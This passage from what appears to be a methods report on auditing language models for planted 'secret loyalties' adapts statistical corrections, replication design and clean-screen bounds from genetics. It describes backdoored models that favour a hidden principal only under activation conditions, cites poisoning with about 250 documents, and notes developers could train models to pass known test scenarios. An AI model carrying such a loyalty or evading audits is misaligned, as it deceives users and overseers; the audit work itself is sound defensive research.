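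The method assumes that the auditor fixed the threshold in advance and that the trajectories are independent. It treats each candidate separately, so it can't correct ranking bias.

The method is also unreliable close to the threshold. For a count of exactly 14, the corrected rate is zero, because every true rate above zero gives an average reported count above 14. The real principal gets exactly 14 in about one in ten of the screens that flag it, and its favouring would then be estimated as zero.

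The auditor can reduce the error the correction introduces by never lowering an estimate below the 5% baseline. Even then, when the true rate is 20%, the correction increases the root mean squared error for a flagged candidate from 3.7 percentage points to 6.9. When the true rate is 10%, it reduces the error from 7.8 points to 5.0, but the auditor doesn't know which case applies.

Ghosh, Zou and Wright (2008), in *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, developed a version of the conditional likelihood correction for genetics that needs only the published estimate and its standard error. They proposed three estimators: the peak of the conditional likelihood, its mean, and the average of the two. For a count of 14, the mean is 7.5% and the average is 3.8%, both less extreme than the peak, which is zero.

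### Using the other candidates

Three other methods use the results for the whole list.

Bootstrap methods repeat the selection on resampled data to estimate how much it inflates the top results. In the original version, the researcher repeatedly draws a random sample of the data, selects the top result in it, and compares that estimate with one from the data left out. The average difference is the estimated bias. *Resampling to Address the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Analysis* distinguishes versions that repeat the whole search, so that a different genetic variant can come top each time, from versions that follow one variant and therefore miss ranking bias, the inflation that comes from picking the top-ranked variant.

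Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, propose a faster bootstrap that needs only the summary results:

1. For each variant, simulate a new estimate from a normal distribution centred on the observed one.
2. Rank the variants by their simulated z-scores.
3. At each rank, subtract the variant's observed z-score from its simulated one. The difference estimates the bias at that rank.
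4. Fit a smooth curve through these differences, and subtract the curve's value from each original score.

One simulated value per variant is enough when there are a million variants, because the curve averages over neighbouring ranks. A lone principal has no neighbours with similar scores, so its correction would depend heavily on a single random draw, and an auditor would have to average many simulations.

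Tweedie's formula takes an empirical Bayes approach, estimating the distribution of true effects from the data instead of assuming one. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, investigates its merits and limits. For z-scores with a standard error of 1, the formula is

corrected z = z + slope of log f(z)

where f is the density of observed z-scores across the whole list. Far from zero, f usually falls as z rises, so the slope is negative and the correction pulls large scores down. In practice, the analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the number in each bin, and takes the slope of the curve's logarithm. The method never needs to know the threshold.

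The difficulty is estimating f where there are few scores. The version for counts of rare events shows this clearly:

corrected count = (x + 1) × (candidates with count x + 1) / (candidates with count x)

If the principal is the only candidate with 17 favouring trajectories and no other candidate has 18, the corrected count is zero. Smoothing avoids this absurd answer, but the correction then depends on how the analyst chose to smooth.

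The simplest of the three methods comes from Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse can predict signals*. They noticed that correcting for multiple testing moves p-values towards 1, which corresponds to moving z-scores towards 0, as correcting for the winner's curse does. Their method adjusts all the p-values with a false discovery rate procedure, then converts them back into z-scores.

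In a one-sided version for the running example, a count of 17 has a p-value of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. If it is the only small p-value in the list, the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment multiplies it by 500, giving 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. This lowers the z-score by 30%, from 4.8 to 3.4. Reducing the excess over the baseline by the same proportion lowers the estimated rate from 20.2% to 15.7%. The argument for the method is an analogy, which does not prove that the result is unbiased, and the size of the correction depends on the length of the list.

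Bigdeli and colleagues tested their method by predicting the results of a larger study. An early study of schizophrenia had found 11 significant regions of the genome. They used its corrected scores to predict 46 significant regions in a study with four times as many people, and 34 of these overlapped with the 105 regions that the larger study reported.

### How the corrections compare on genetic data

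Forde and colleagues compared all these approaches by simulating studies of a million variants under eight conditions, varying the sample size (30,000 or 300,000 people), how heritable the trait was and how many variants affected it. They produced 100 data sets for each condition and measured the error of the estimates that passed the threshold.

They also used UK Biobank data on body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes. For each trait, they split roughly 333,000 people into random halves, searched for associations in one half and used the other half's estimates as a proxy for the true effects. They then swapped the halves, which gave six tests in total.

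At the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, conditional likelihood gave worse estimates than no correction in most of the simulated conditions, often because it overcorrected results near the threshold. In five of the six tests on real data, at least one of the three estimators proposed by Ghosh and colleagues had a larger error than the raw estimates. The new bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error by 15% on average in the simulations, and the mean squared error by about 40% on the body mass index and height data. Forde and colleagues found that none of the bootstrap, empirical Bayes and the method based on false discovery rates was clearly best.

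In one of the diabetes tests, every correction made the estimates worse. Only 31 variants passed the threshold, and they were so closely linked that they represented one or two independent signals. Their effects happened to be stronger in the second half of the data, so shrinking the estimates moved them in the wrong direction. Forde and colleagues suggest that researchers need at least 30 independent signals to be confident in using empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or the false-discovery method.

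With a much more lenient threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, thousands of variants passed, and every method improved on the raw estimates in all six tests. The last three methods reduced the mean squared error by 65% to 70% on average.

### Correcting one or two flags

A screen for a secret loyalty may produce only one or two flags, far fewer than 30. Methods that use the whole list would then rely almost entirely on data from candidates with no real effect. These methods are better suited to an inventory of dozens of mild biases, provided that each candidate has enough trajectories for its counts to be roughly normally distributed.

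For a single flag, the auditor can state a prior instead of estimating one from the data. Suppose the auditor gives a 10% chance that one of the 500 candidates is real, and thinks a real principal's rate is equally likely to be 10%, 15%, 20% or 30%. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the flagged candidate is real and its expected rate if it is.

| Favouring trajectories out of 84 | Raw rate | Conditional likelihood | False-discovery method | Probability that the candidate is real | Expected rate if real |
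|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16.7% | 0% | 10.5% | 17% | 16.7% |
| 15 | 17.9% | 10.9% | 12.4% | 43% | 17.5% |
| 17 | 20.2% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 93% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 99.9% | 23.2% |

The last two columns show separately what a single corrected rate combines. A count of 15 most likely comes from either an innocent candidate with a rate of 5% or a real principal with a rate of about 17.5%. The corrected rates of 10.9% and 12.4% blend these two possibilities, and a true rate near 11% is not especially likely.

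If the prior is right, these figures need no further correction for the threshold. But an auditor who expected mostly weak loyalties would get lower rates.

### Estimates from fresh data

Bowden and Dudbridge point out that no unbiased estimate of the top-ranked effect exists if researchers have only the data they used to select it. New trajectories solve this problem because the luck that helped the candidate pass does not carry over to them.

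In the two-stage design, the auditor could report the rate from the 80 second-stage trajectories and ignore the first 27. That estimate is unbiased only if the auditor reports it regardless of its value. If the auditor reports only candidates that also reach the second threshold of 12, the winner's curse again inflates the estimates. A candidate with a true rate of 10% passes the second stage about 10% of the time, and when it passes, its second-stage rate averages 16.3%. The real principal's rate averages 20.8% when it passes. The auditor should therefore either publish the second-stage rates of all 76 or so survivors, or run another batch for the flagged candidates and publish the result whatever it is.

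Bowden and Dudbridge adapt a method from clinical trials to include the first stage without bringing back the bias. They take the usual weighted average of the two stages and subtract a correction that depends on how close the candidate came to being ranked differently or excluded. Among all unbiased estimates that take the first-stage ranking as given, theirs has the smallest variance.

The same principle works for counts with a fixed first-stage cut-off. Suppose the model favours a candidate in 7 of 27 first-stage trajectories and 14 of 80 second-stage ones, 21 in total. If the true rate is the same in both stages, then once the total is known, the way it splits between the stages says nothing more about the rate. The auditor can therefore average the second-stage rate over every split of the 21 that would have passed the first stage:

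1. Without a cut-off, the first stage would contain 21 × 27 / 107 = 5.30 of the favouring trajectories on average.
2. Excluding splits with fewer than three in the first stage, which have a probability of 5.2%, raises this average to 5.49.
3. The remaining 15.51 belong to the second stage, so the estimate is 15.51 / 80 = 19.4%.

Simple pooling gives 19.6%, and the second stage alone gives 17.5%. If the true rate is 20%, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 4.0 points, compared with 4.5 for the second stage alone. The gain is modest because the first stage is much smaller than the second. Like the second-stage rate, the combined estimate must be reported whether or not the candidate passes the second threshold.

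Bowden and Dudbridge applied their estimator to ten variants linked to type 1 diabetes. All ten looked stronger in the original scan than in the follow-up. For the top-ranked variant, the odds ratio (the factor by which the variant multiplies the odds of disease) was 1.37 in the scan and 1.16 in the follow-up. An ordinary weighted average gave 1.23, and their estimator gave 1.19.

In their simulations, the combined estimator always had a smaller error than the second stage alone, and the difference was largest when the second stage was small. But an estimator by Zhong and Prentice, which corrects only for the threshold and stays slightly biased, usually had the smallest error, so removing all the bias usually meant accepting a larger error.

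Both calculations assume that candidates' results are independent. *Accounting for selection and correlation in the analysis of two-stage genome-wide association* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2016) extends the estimator to correlated results. An auditor would need this extension when testing a parent company and its subsidiary on the same scenarios.

### Choosing the prompt or the judge afterwards

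An auditor who tries several prompt templates and reports the one with the strongest effect also tends to overstate that effect. Suppose ten templates all bring out the loyalty at a true rate of 20%, and the auditor runs 84 trajectories with each. The highest of the ten observed rates will be about 27% on average.

Choosing the template separately for each candidate also raises the probability of at least one false flag in the screen from 3.4% to about 30%, because each innocent candidate now has ten chances to reach the threshold of 14.

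Clinical trials that test several treatments and continue with the best-performing one have the same problem. *Estimation in multi‐arm two‐stage trials with treatment selection and time‐to‐event endpoint* shows that the rejected treatments, in contrast, look worse than they are. If ten templates all have a true rate of 20%, the nine rejected ones will have an average observed rate of about 19.3%. The same bias affects the activation conditions that an auditor reports as not bringing out a loyalty, because they were selected partly on chance results that made their rates look low.

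*Estimation after subpopulation selection in adaptive seamless trials* reports that the bias also grows when the choice comes later in a trial. If the auditor chooses after 21 trajectories per template and runs 63 more with the winner, the pooled rate overstates the truth by about 3 points, half the overstatement from choosing at the end. The rate from the 63 new trajectories alone is unbiased. Choosing early takes 273 trajectories instead of 840.

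The method that scores best in a screen is sometimes truly more effective than the others. When Lamerton and Roger named only the principal, direct questioning accounted for all five of the 7B model's exposures but only a fifth of the completions. If the five techniques were equally effective and the completions independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4,000. However, direct questioning did less well on the other two models. Pooling its results across all three gives a rate of 12% (11 of 90), which is safer for planning a new screen than the 7B model's rate alone.

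Choosing the judge that reports the highest favouring rate also risks choosing the one with the most false alarms. Luck plays a smaller part here, because judges that score the same transcripts tend to give similar results. The auditor should choose the judge by its accuracy on hand-labelled transcripts, and choose templates using a model with a planted loyalty or trajectories set aside for the purpose. Both choices must then stay fixed for every candidate and control.

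### What to report beside a flagged rate

An audit should give readers enough information to judge how much selection could have inflated the result. For the candidate with 17 favouring trajectories out of 84, the auditor should report that count, the threshold of 14, the number of candidates tested, and every template and judge tried. The auditor should also report the power, which is 81% for a true rate of 20% but only 4% for a true rate of 10%.

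The confidence interval needs correcting as well as the estimate. The ordinary 95% interval for 17 of 84 is 13% to 30%, which seems to rule out a weak loyalty. An interval that accounts for the threshold is 6.5% to 30%, so the true rate could be barely above the baseline. The auditor should report the corrected estimate of 18% next to the raw 20%, name the correction method, and give the rate from any fresh trajectories separately.

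## Planning a replication

Suppose a screen of 500 candidates flags a mining company, which the model favoured in 17 of 84 trajectories. Correcting for the winner's curse lowers the estimated rate from 20% to 18%, but doesn't explain why the rate is high. The cause could be a loyalty, luck, an odd set of prompts or a judge that reports favouritism too readily. A replication repeats the test with something changed, and each change rules out a different explanation.

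| What changes | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same prompts | Luck in the model's replies | Quirks of the prompts |
| New wording for the same scenarios | A phrase that happens to help the company | Facts in the scenarios that favour its side |
| New scenarios | Any peculiarity of the first set | Fame, and mistakes by the judge |
| Another judge | One judge's misreadings | Misreadings that judges share |
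| Another audit team | Coding errors and unreported choices by the first team | Errors in tools that both teams use |
| Another checkpoint | Behaviour peculiar to one saved copy of the model | Innocent preferences from shared training data |

A sensible first replication uses new scenarios and a second judge, but keeps the same checkpoint, candidate and definition of favouring. New scenarios require new runs, so this also tests whether the first result was luck. If the replication fails, rerunning the original prompts can help explain why. A lower rate on those prompts would suggest that the first result was luck, while an unchanged rate would suggest that it depended on the prompts.

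A failure to replicate on another checkpoint is harder to interpret, because later training may have removed the loyalty, or someone may have installed it after an earlier checkpoint. None of these changes rules out fame as the explanation, since the company is equally famous in every version of the test, so the replication still needs matched controls.

### Why the same prompts give the same answer

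Suppose the mining company is innocent, with a true rate of 5% across all possible scenarios, and the correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt is 0.5. A prompt that favoured the company once will do so again with probability

0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5%

and a prompt that did not will favour it next time with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. A rerun of all 84 prompts therefore gives an average count of 17 × 0.525 + 67 × 0.025 = 10.6. A count of nine is enough for a p-value below 5%, so the rerun would wrongly confirm the flag about 80% of the time. With 84 new scenarios, the chance is 2.5%. The problem is smaller when prompts matter less. If ρ is 0.1, the rerun averages 5.5, close to the 4.2 expected from new scenarios.

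Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates it with a thought experiment in which an experimenter tests a few nouns and a few verbs, finds a reliable difference between those particular words, and wrongly extends it to the whole language. The paper also warns that people have poor intuitions about which prompt changes will affect a language model, so an auditor can't assume that the wording is irrelevant.

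The GSM-Symbolic study reported that 25 language models did worse on 100 school maths problems when the names and numbers in them changed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-evaluated 20 of those models with a method that treats the 100 problems as a sample from a larger population. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The researchers then tested those eight with four new prompt formats, and five showed no significant change under any of them. Some of the non-significant effects may be real but too small to detect with only 100 underlying problems.

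In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes 43.8% of the uncertainty in a safety evaluation of 141 model responses to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to the wording of the grading prompt. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These figures will differ in other evaluations, so Messing recommends a small pilot that varies everything at once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the same statistical theory to studies that use language models as raters.

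### What geneticists require

*Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), by a working group of two US research institutes, sets out standards for replication in genetics. The table pairs its main criteria with their equivalents in an audit.

| Genetics | Audit |
|---|---|
| A sample large enough to tell the proposed effect from none | Enough trajectories to tell the corrected rate from the baseline |
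| Independent data, preferably not one study split in two | New scenarios, preferably not half of the original set |
| The same or a very similar trait | The same definition of favouring |
| A similar population, with notable differences described | The same checkpoint and system prompt, with any differences described |
| The same variant or a near-perfect stand-in, with an effect of similar size and direction | The same candidate, favoured to a similar degree |
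| Significance first under the original genetic model | The original statistical test before any alternative |
| A smaller p-value when the studies are combined, where possible | Stronger evidence from the pooled data than from the screen alone |

A negative replication has to meet the same standards and have enough power to detect the effect. The working group urged journals to publish such studies, because researchers deciding whether to pursue a finding need to know about earlier failures to replicate it.

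### How often genetic findings replicate

*Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argued early on that even powerful, well-designed studies would struggle to replicate genome-wide findings. For *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) later collected 332 papers that had attempted a replication for traits such as height. The 100 papers that gave enough information to analyse had tried to replicate 1,652 independent findings, of which 793 (48%) replicated at a p-value below 0.05.

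The effects as first reported predicted 1,498 successful replications, and correcting for the winner's curse reduced the prediction to 888. Most of the remaining gap between predicted and actual replications came from two features of the papers. Some replications were in people of different ancestry, and many papers gave only the maximum sample size, although some variants had data from fewer people. In the 39 papers without either problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred.

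The match is reassuring about both the correction and genetics, but it covers only replications reported in the same paper as the discovery, and independent teams may have had less success. It also shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the power of the follow-up studies. *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data* tested thousands of established genetic associations in two groups of patients and replicated 53.8% in one group and 5.8% in the other. The second group's estimates of disease risk were much less precise, so low power probably explains much of the difference.

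*Genome-wide rare variant analysis for thousands of phenotypes in over 70,000 exomes* followed up 39 findings in a smaller second group. All 39 effects went in the original direction and 82% had p-values below 0.05, but only 46% met the strictest definition of replication, which was passing the Bonferroni threshold for 39 tests.

### How many trajectories the follow-up needs

The follow-up needs correction only for the candidates it tests, as in the second stage of a two-stage screen, so if it tests only one company, the significance threshold is 5%. The table gives the smallest number of new trajectories that achieves 90% power at the planned rate, assuming a known baseline of 5%.

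| Planned rate | Trajectories | Confirm at | Power if the true rate is 18% | Power if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2% (uncorrected) | 38 | 5 | 84% | 33% |
| 18% (corrected) | 50 | 6 | 91% | 38% |
| 15% | 77 | 8 | 98% | 51% |
| 10% | 233 | 18 | over 99% | 90% |

Planning from the corrected rate of 18% is better than planning from the raw rate, but the follow-up may still be too small. The corrected interval for the company runs from 6.5% to 30%, and if the true rate is 10%, a follow-up of 50 trajectories will fail 62% of the time. For this reason, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, a textbook chapter, advises that replication samples ideally be larger than the original ones.

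A replication can spend its whole budget on one name instead of spreading it over 500. At the Petri prices given earlier, 233 trajectories cost between $190 and $360. If the auditor estimates the baseline from a matched control, the replication needs about 475 trajectories each for the company and the control, at a total cost of $790 to $1,450. These 950 or so trajectories are about 2% of the number in the one-stage screen. The auditor can therefore afford to plan for the weakest loyalty that would matter, as in the screen, and ignore the estimated rate.

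Small follow-ups also make failures hard to interpret. Under the prior used in the previous section, a count of 17 out of 84 gives the company a 93% probability of being the real principal. If the follow-up of 50 trajectories then fails, the probability falls only to 58%, compared with about 2% if the follow-up of 233 fails. A success with 50 trajectories raises it to 99.7%, so the small study gives a clear answer only if it succeeds. These probabilities assume that the baseline is right and that the new scenarios trigger the loyalty as well as the old ones did.

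### Measuring replicability

An auditor could pool the two studies and calculate one p-value, but a strong first result can hide a failed replication. Suppose the model favours the company in 3 of the 50 new trajectories, a rate of 6%. The pooled count is 20 out of 134, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This still passes the Bonferroni threshold of 10⁻⁴, even though the new data look like the baseline. (It would fail the working group's last criterion, because the p-value from the screen alone was 7.8 × 10⁻⁷.)

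Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2013), in *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings*, propose a measure that requires evidence from both studies. The null hypothesis for a pooled p-value is that neither study contains a real effect. Theirs is that at most one does. The r-value of a finding is the lowest error rate at which the finding counts as replicated. In its simplest form, which controls the FWER and divides the permitted error equally between the studies, it is

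r = the larger of 2 × m × p₁ and 2 × R × p₂

where m is the number of candidates screened, R is the number followed up, and p₁ and p₂ are the p-values from the two studies. The screen pays for all 500 candidates and the follow-up only for those it tests. With 3 favouring trajectories out of 50, p₂ is 0.46 and the r-value is 0.92, so the finding has not replicated. With 9 out of 50, p₂ is 0.00076 and the r-value is 0.0015.

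The version for the false discovery rate also accounts for each finding's rank among the others. Heller and colleagues applied it to a study of Crohn's disease that followed up 126 variants. They found 52 with r-values of 0.05 or less, but these were not the 52 with the smallest pooled p-values. The variant with the 35th smallest pooled p-value, for example, had an r-value of 0.09.

A low r-value does not show that the model is loyal. If both studies used a judge that scores neutral replies as loyal, both p-values would be too small, and so would the r-value.

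### Which of several similar actors is the principal

A replication may confirm that the model favours the mining company even though the model is actually loyal to the parent company, the chief executive or the government that owns a stake. Geneticists face the same problem, because variants near one that causes a disease will also appear linked to the disease. Several studies replicated the association between breast cancer and four variants in a gene called *FGFR2*, but those replications do not show which of the four, if any, affects the risk. Geneticists call finding the responsible variant fine-mapping.

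The working group wanted researchers to keep fine-mapping separate from replication. In one of its examples, a study of Irish families linked the gene *DTNBP1* to schizophrenia, and other European studies seemed to confirm the link but reported different risk variants. Similarly, if an auditor flags a chief executive and then finds that the model favours the executive's company, the second result is a new finding that needs its own test, not a replication of the first.

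A head-to-head test, in which the candidates' interests conflict, is the equivalent of fine-mapping. For example, the mining company and its parent might disagree over who should pay to clean up a river. Each scenario forces the model to side with one of them, and the auditor randomises which company takes which role. A model with no preference will side with each company half the time. If the loyalty makes the model side with the mining company 65% of the time, 69 scenarios give 80% power at a threshold of 5%.

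To name the company as the principal, the auditor has to show that the model favors it over every plausible rival. With four rivals, each test can use the full 5% significance level, because a false claim requires the company to win a test against a rival that the model favors at least as much. But the company has to win all four tests, which lowers power. About 120 scenarios per rival, or 480 in total, give roughly an 80% chance of winning all four if the tests are independent. The auditor should run the same tests on a comparison model in case the company wins only because it is better known than its rivals.

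The rivals should include actors who were not on the original list, because the real principal may be one of them. If the model favours every member of a group over outsiders but no member over the others, it may be loyal to the whole group. This can happen by accident, as it did with Lamerton and Roger's less selective model, which favoured politicians similar to its principal.

That model also had a more basic flaw. When users held extreme views against the principal, the judge still scored its behaviour as loyal in 39 of 100 conversations. It seemed to have learned to respond to extreme content about the politician, whichever side the user took. A follow-up should therefore include scenarios in which a user wants to harm the candidate. If the model helps the candidate's enemies just as much, the auditor has found a weakness in its refusals but little evidence of loyalty.

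### Fixing the plan in advance

A replication loses its value if the auditor can adjust it after seeing the results. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used language models to label text, in which the choice of model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects. An auditor who wants to confirm a flag, or a developer who wants to dismiss one, has the same freedom to choose.

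Before running any trajectories, the auditor should write down:

- the candidate, the checkpoint and the behaviour that counts as favouring
- how to generate the scenarios and controls
- the judge and its instructions
- the number of trajectories, the threshold and the weakest effect the test can reliably detect
- what to do with trajectories that crash or that the judge refuses to score

Lamerton and Roger found that their judge persistently refused to score at least one turn in 169 of 3,500 conversations. Most of the unscored turns came from conversations that met the activation condition, where the loyalty was most likely to show. Dropping those conversations or counting them as innocent could therefore hide a loyalty. The auditor can send them to a second judge or to a person, and should base the power calculation on the number scored.

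The auditor can publish the plan or, if publication would warn the developer, deposit it with a third party. The scenarios should stay secret until the test is over, since a developer could train the model to behave well on them. A developer that hosts the model can also record every prompt sent to it, so each further replication needs new scenarios. Ideally, a second team writes them from the definition of the behaviour without seeing the first set.

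If the auditor may want to extend the test after seeing the result, the plan should specify e-values instead of a p-value.

### Using other developers' models as negative controls

The auditor can also run the replication on models from other developers. If those models favour the mining company as often as the audited model does, the most likely explanation is an innocent one that applies to all of them, such as the company's good reputation or scenarios that make its case too strong. This assumes that nobody has planted the same loyalty in several developers' models.

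That assumption is plausible for an attacker who needs an insider at each developer, but weaker for one who plants text on the web. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Several developers could collect the same documents. A developer may also train its model on another model's outputs, which could pass on a preference. If one comparison model out of four shares the suspicious behaviour, the auditor should investigate both that model and the flagged one before dismissing the flag.

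A difference between the models is also weak evidence of loyalty by itself. If five models differ for ordinary reasons in how much they favor the company, one of them has to favor it most, and there is a one in five chance that it is the audited model. Running more trajectories would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't change this chance. To lower it to 5%, the auditor would need 19 comparison models from developers whose methods and data are largely independent.

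## What a clean screen can rule out

If a screen of 500 candidates produces no flags, the auditor still has to explain what the result means. An auditor could truthfully report "we found no evidence of a secret loyalty" after a careful screen or after one that could never have found anything. A more useful report would give the strength of loyalty that the screen could have missed and the conditions under which the auditor looked for it.

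### A count of zero

If a model favours a candidate at a true rate of p, the chance that n independent trajectories all come out neutral is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 of 30, the bound is 9.5%. (The 11% given earlier for the same result is the upper end of a two-sided interval.) Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trajectories without a favouring one, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of trajectories closely approximates the bound.

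The bound applies to the average rate over the conversations tested. An average of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance of showing the loyalty in each conversation, or that it always shows it in one conversation out of a hundred. If the activation condition never comes up, we should expect a count of zero. Lamerton and Roger got zero detections whenever their static tests did not name the principal, even though the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time under the right condition.

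Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment unless the evaluator can argue that the two settings are alike. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

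### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur's main question is how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose an unsafe model produces harmful output at a rate p_u and an acceptable one at a lower rate p_s. Seeing no harm in n independent trials multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

If an unsafe model does harm in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, 138 clean trials halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and 458 divide them by ten. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials only multiply the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A clean screen is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even an unsafe model would probably have passed.

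Solving the formula for the rate gives a boundary:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

Here N is the largest number of independent trials the evaluator can run, r is p_s / p_u, and τ is the factor by which the result has to multiply the odds. With 100,000 trials, r of 0.5 and τ of 0.5, the boundary is about 0.0014%. For anything rarer, the evaluator can't run enough trials, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence. Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two mistakes is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds start out even, τ is 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

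Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results, and calculates that if an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. This is less striking than it sounds because a run with one harmful output also points towards safety, as Kaur acknowledges. The unsafe model would produce about five.

The formula becomes more useful for audits when it describes a whole procedure instead of a single prompt. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it finds harm in a safe one. Then n clean runs multiply the odds by

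Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If a procedure flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean run cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction if the harm rate were 0.1%. If the procedure instead flags 85% of safe models, five clean runs together reduce the odds slightly less than that. If it flags 90% of both, a clean run leaves the odds unchanged. An auditor therefore needs to know the hit rate on safe models as well as on unsafe ones. In Lamerton and Roger's Petri audits of their smallest model, the hit rates were 40% for the loyal version and 70% for the untrained one, so a clean run taken at face value would double the odds of a loyalty.

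Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. The same caution applies to a screen, where the auditor can treat all 500 tests as a single run. This simplifies the formula because the innocent candidates are equally likely to stay below the threshold whether or not a real principal is on the list. Their probabilities cancel, so Λ₀ is 1 minus the power. The table assumes a 10% prior chance that one of the 500 candidates is real and uses the one-stage screen, which runs 84 trajectories per candidate and flags at 14.

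| Favouring rate of a real principal | Power | Chance of a loyalty after a clean screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 9.6% |
| 15% | 38% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 81% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 0.02% |

A clean screen is strong evidence against an obvious loyalty but almost no evidence against a weak one. If missing a loyalty is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the auditor needs the odds of a loyalty after a clean screen to be below 1 to 100. With a prior probability of 10%, that requires 91% power, or about 105 trajectories per candidate if the favouring rate is 20%.

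### Clearing the whole list

An auditor who flags candidate objectives from a list of 500 has 500 chances of a false positive, so the threshold for each has to be strict. Claiming that every candidate lies below some limit requires no such correction.

Suppose the limit is 20%. A candidate passes if the model favours it in at most 10 of 84 trajectories, which would happen only 3.7% of the time if the true rate were 20%. All 500 candidates must pass before the auditor claims that every rate is below 20%. If any candidate's true rate is 20% or more, the auditor can make this false claim only if that candidate passes. The chance of that is at most 3.7%, regardless of the results for the other 499.

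Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The head-to-head tests against four rivals in the previous section relied on the same reasoning. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) distinguishes two claims a company might make about a change to its product. Claiming that the change improves at least one measure requires a stricter significance level for each test, but claiming that it makes none of them worse does not.

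It is hard to get every candidate to pass, even when all are innocent. An innocent candidate reaches 11 or more only 0.3% of the time, but the chance that 500 innocent candidates all pass is only 21%. Running 106 trajectories per candidate and passing those with 14 or fewer raises that chance to 88%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that tests requiring every null hypothesis to be rejected are conservative, since two independent true nulls would both be rejected with probability only α². *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions loosening the individual tests to recover power. That would be a mistake in a loyalty screen, because there may be exactly one real principal, and the guarantee then depends entirely on that principal's test.

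The auditor doesn't have to choose the limit in advance. The highest of the 500 individual 95% upper bounds is also a valid 95% bound on the highest true rate, because it can be too low only if the most favoured candidate's own bound is too low. In a screen of 500 innocent candidates with 84 trajectories each, the highest count is typically 11, which gives a bound of about 21%. If the highest count is 13, one short of a flag, the bound is 23.5%. A screen with no flags therefore does not by itself rule out the 20% loyalty it was designed to find.

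### A margin above the baseline

With a baseline rate of 5%, only 1.3% of innocent candidates would have a count of zero in 84 trajectories. So the auditor can't claim that the model never favours a candidate, only that any loyalty raises the rate above baseline by at most a certain margin. Similarly, drug researchers who want to show that two medicines act alike set a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies within it in both directions. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) traces the standard version of that test to the intersection-union principle, since the difference has to fall within both limits.

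A limit of 20% is a margin of 15 percentage points. A margin of 5 points requires many more trajectories. For an 80% chance that 500 innocent candidates all pass, the auditor needs about 650 trajectories per candidate, or 325,000 in total. If the baseline comes from a matched control of the same size, the usual approximation gives about 1,070 trajectories for each candidate and another 1,070 for its control.

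When the auditor is clearing candidates, the dangerous mistake is to assume a baseline that is too high, which hides loyalties, whereas a baseline that is too low produces false alarms when the auditor is looking for flags. For example, suppose an obscure company has a true baseline of 1% and the model favours it in 9% of trajectories. That rate is below a limit of 10%, even though the model favours the company 8 percentage points more often than it should.

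### Clearing some candidates and not others

An auditor may want to clear most of the list even if a few candidates fail. A correction is then needed again, because each certificate is another chance to be wrong. With a Bonferroni correction for 500 certificates, a candidate may have at most four favouring trajectories out of 84 to be certified as below 20%. Only 59% of innocent candidates would meet this limit. If the auditor assumes that the list contains at most one real principal, no correction is needed, because only one certificate could be false. The limit then goes back to ten, and 99.7% of innocent candidates pass.

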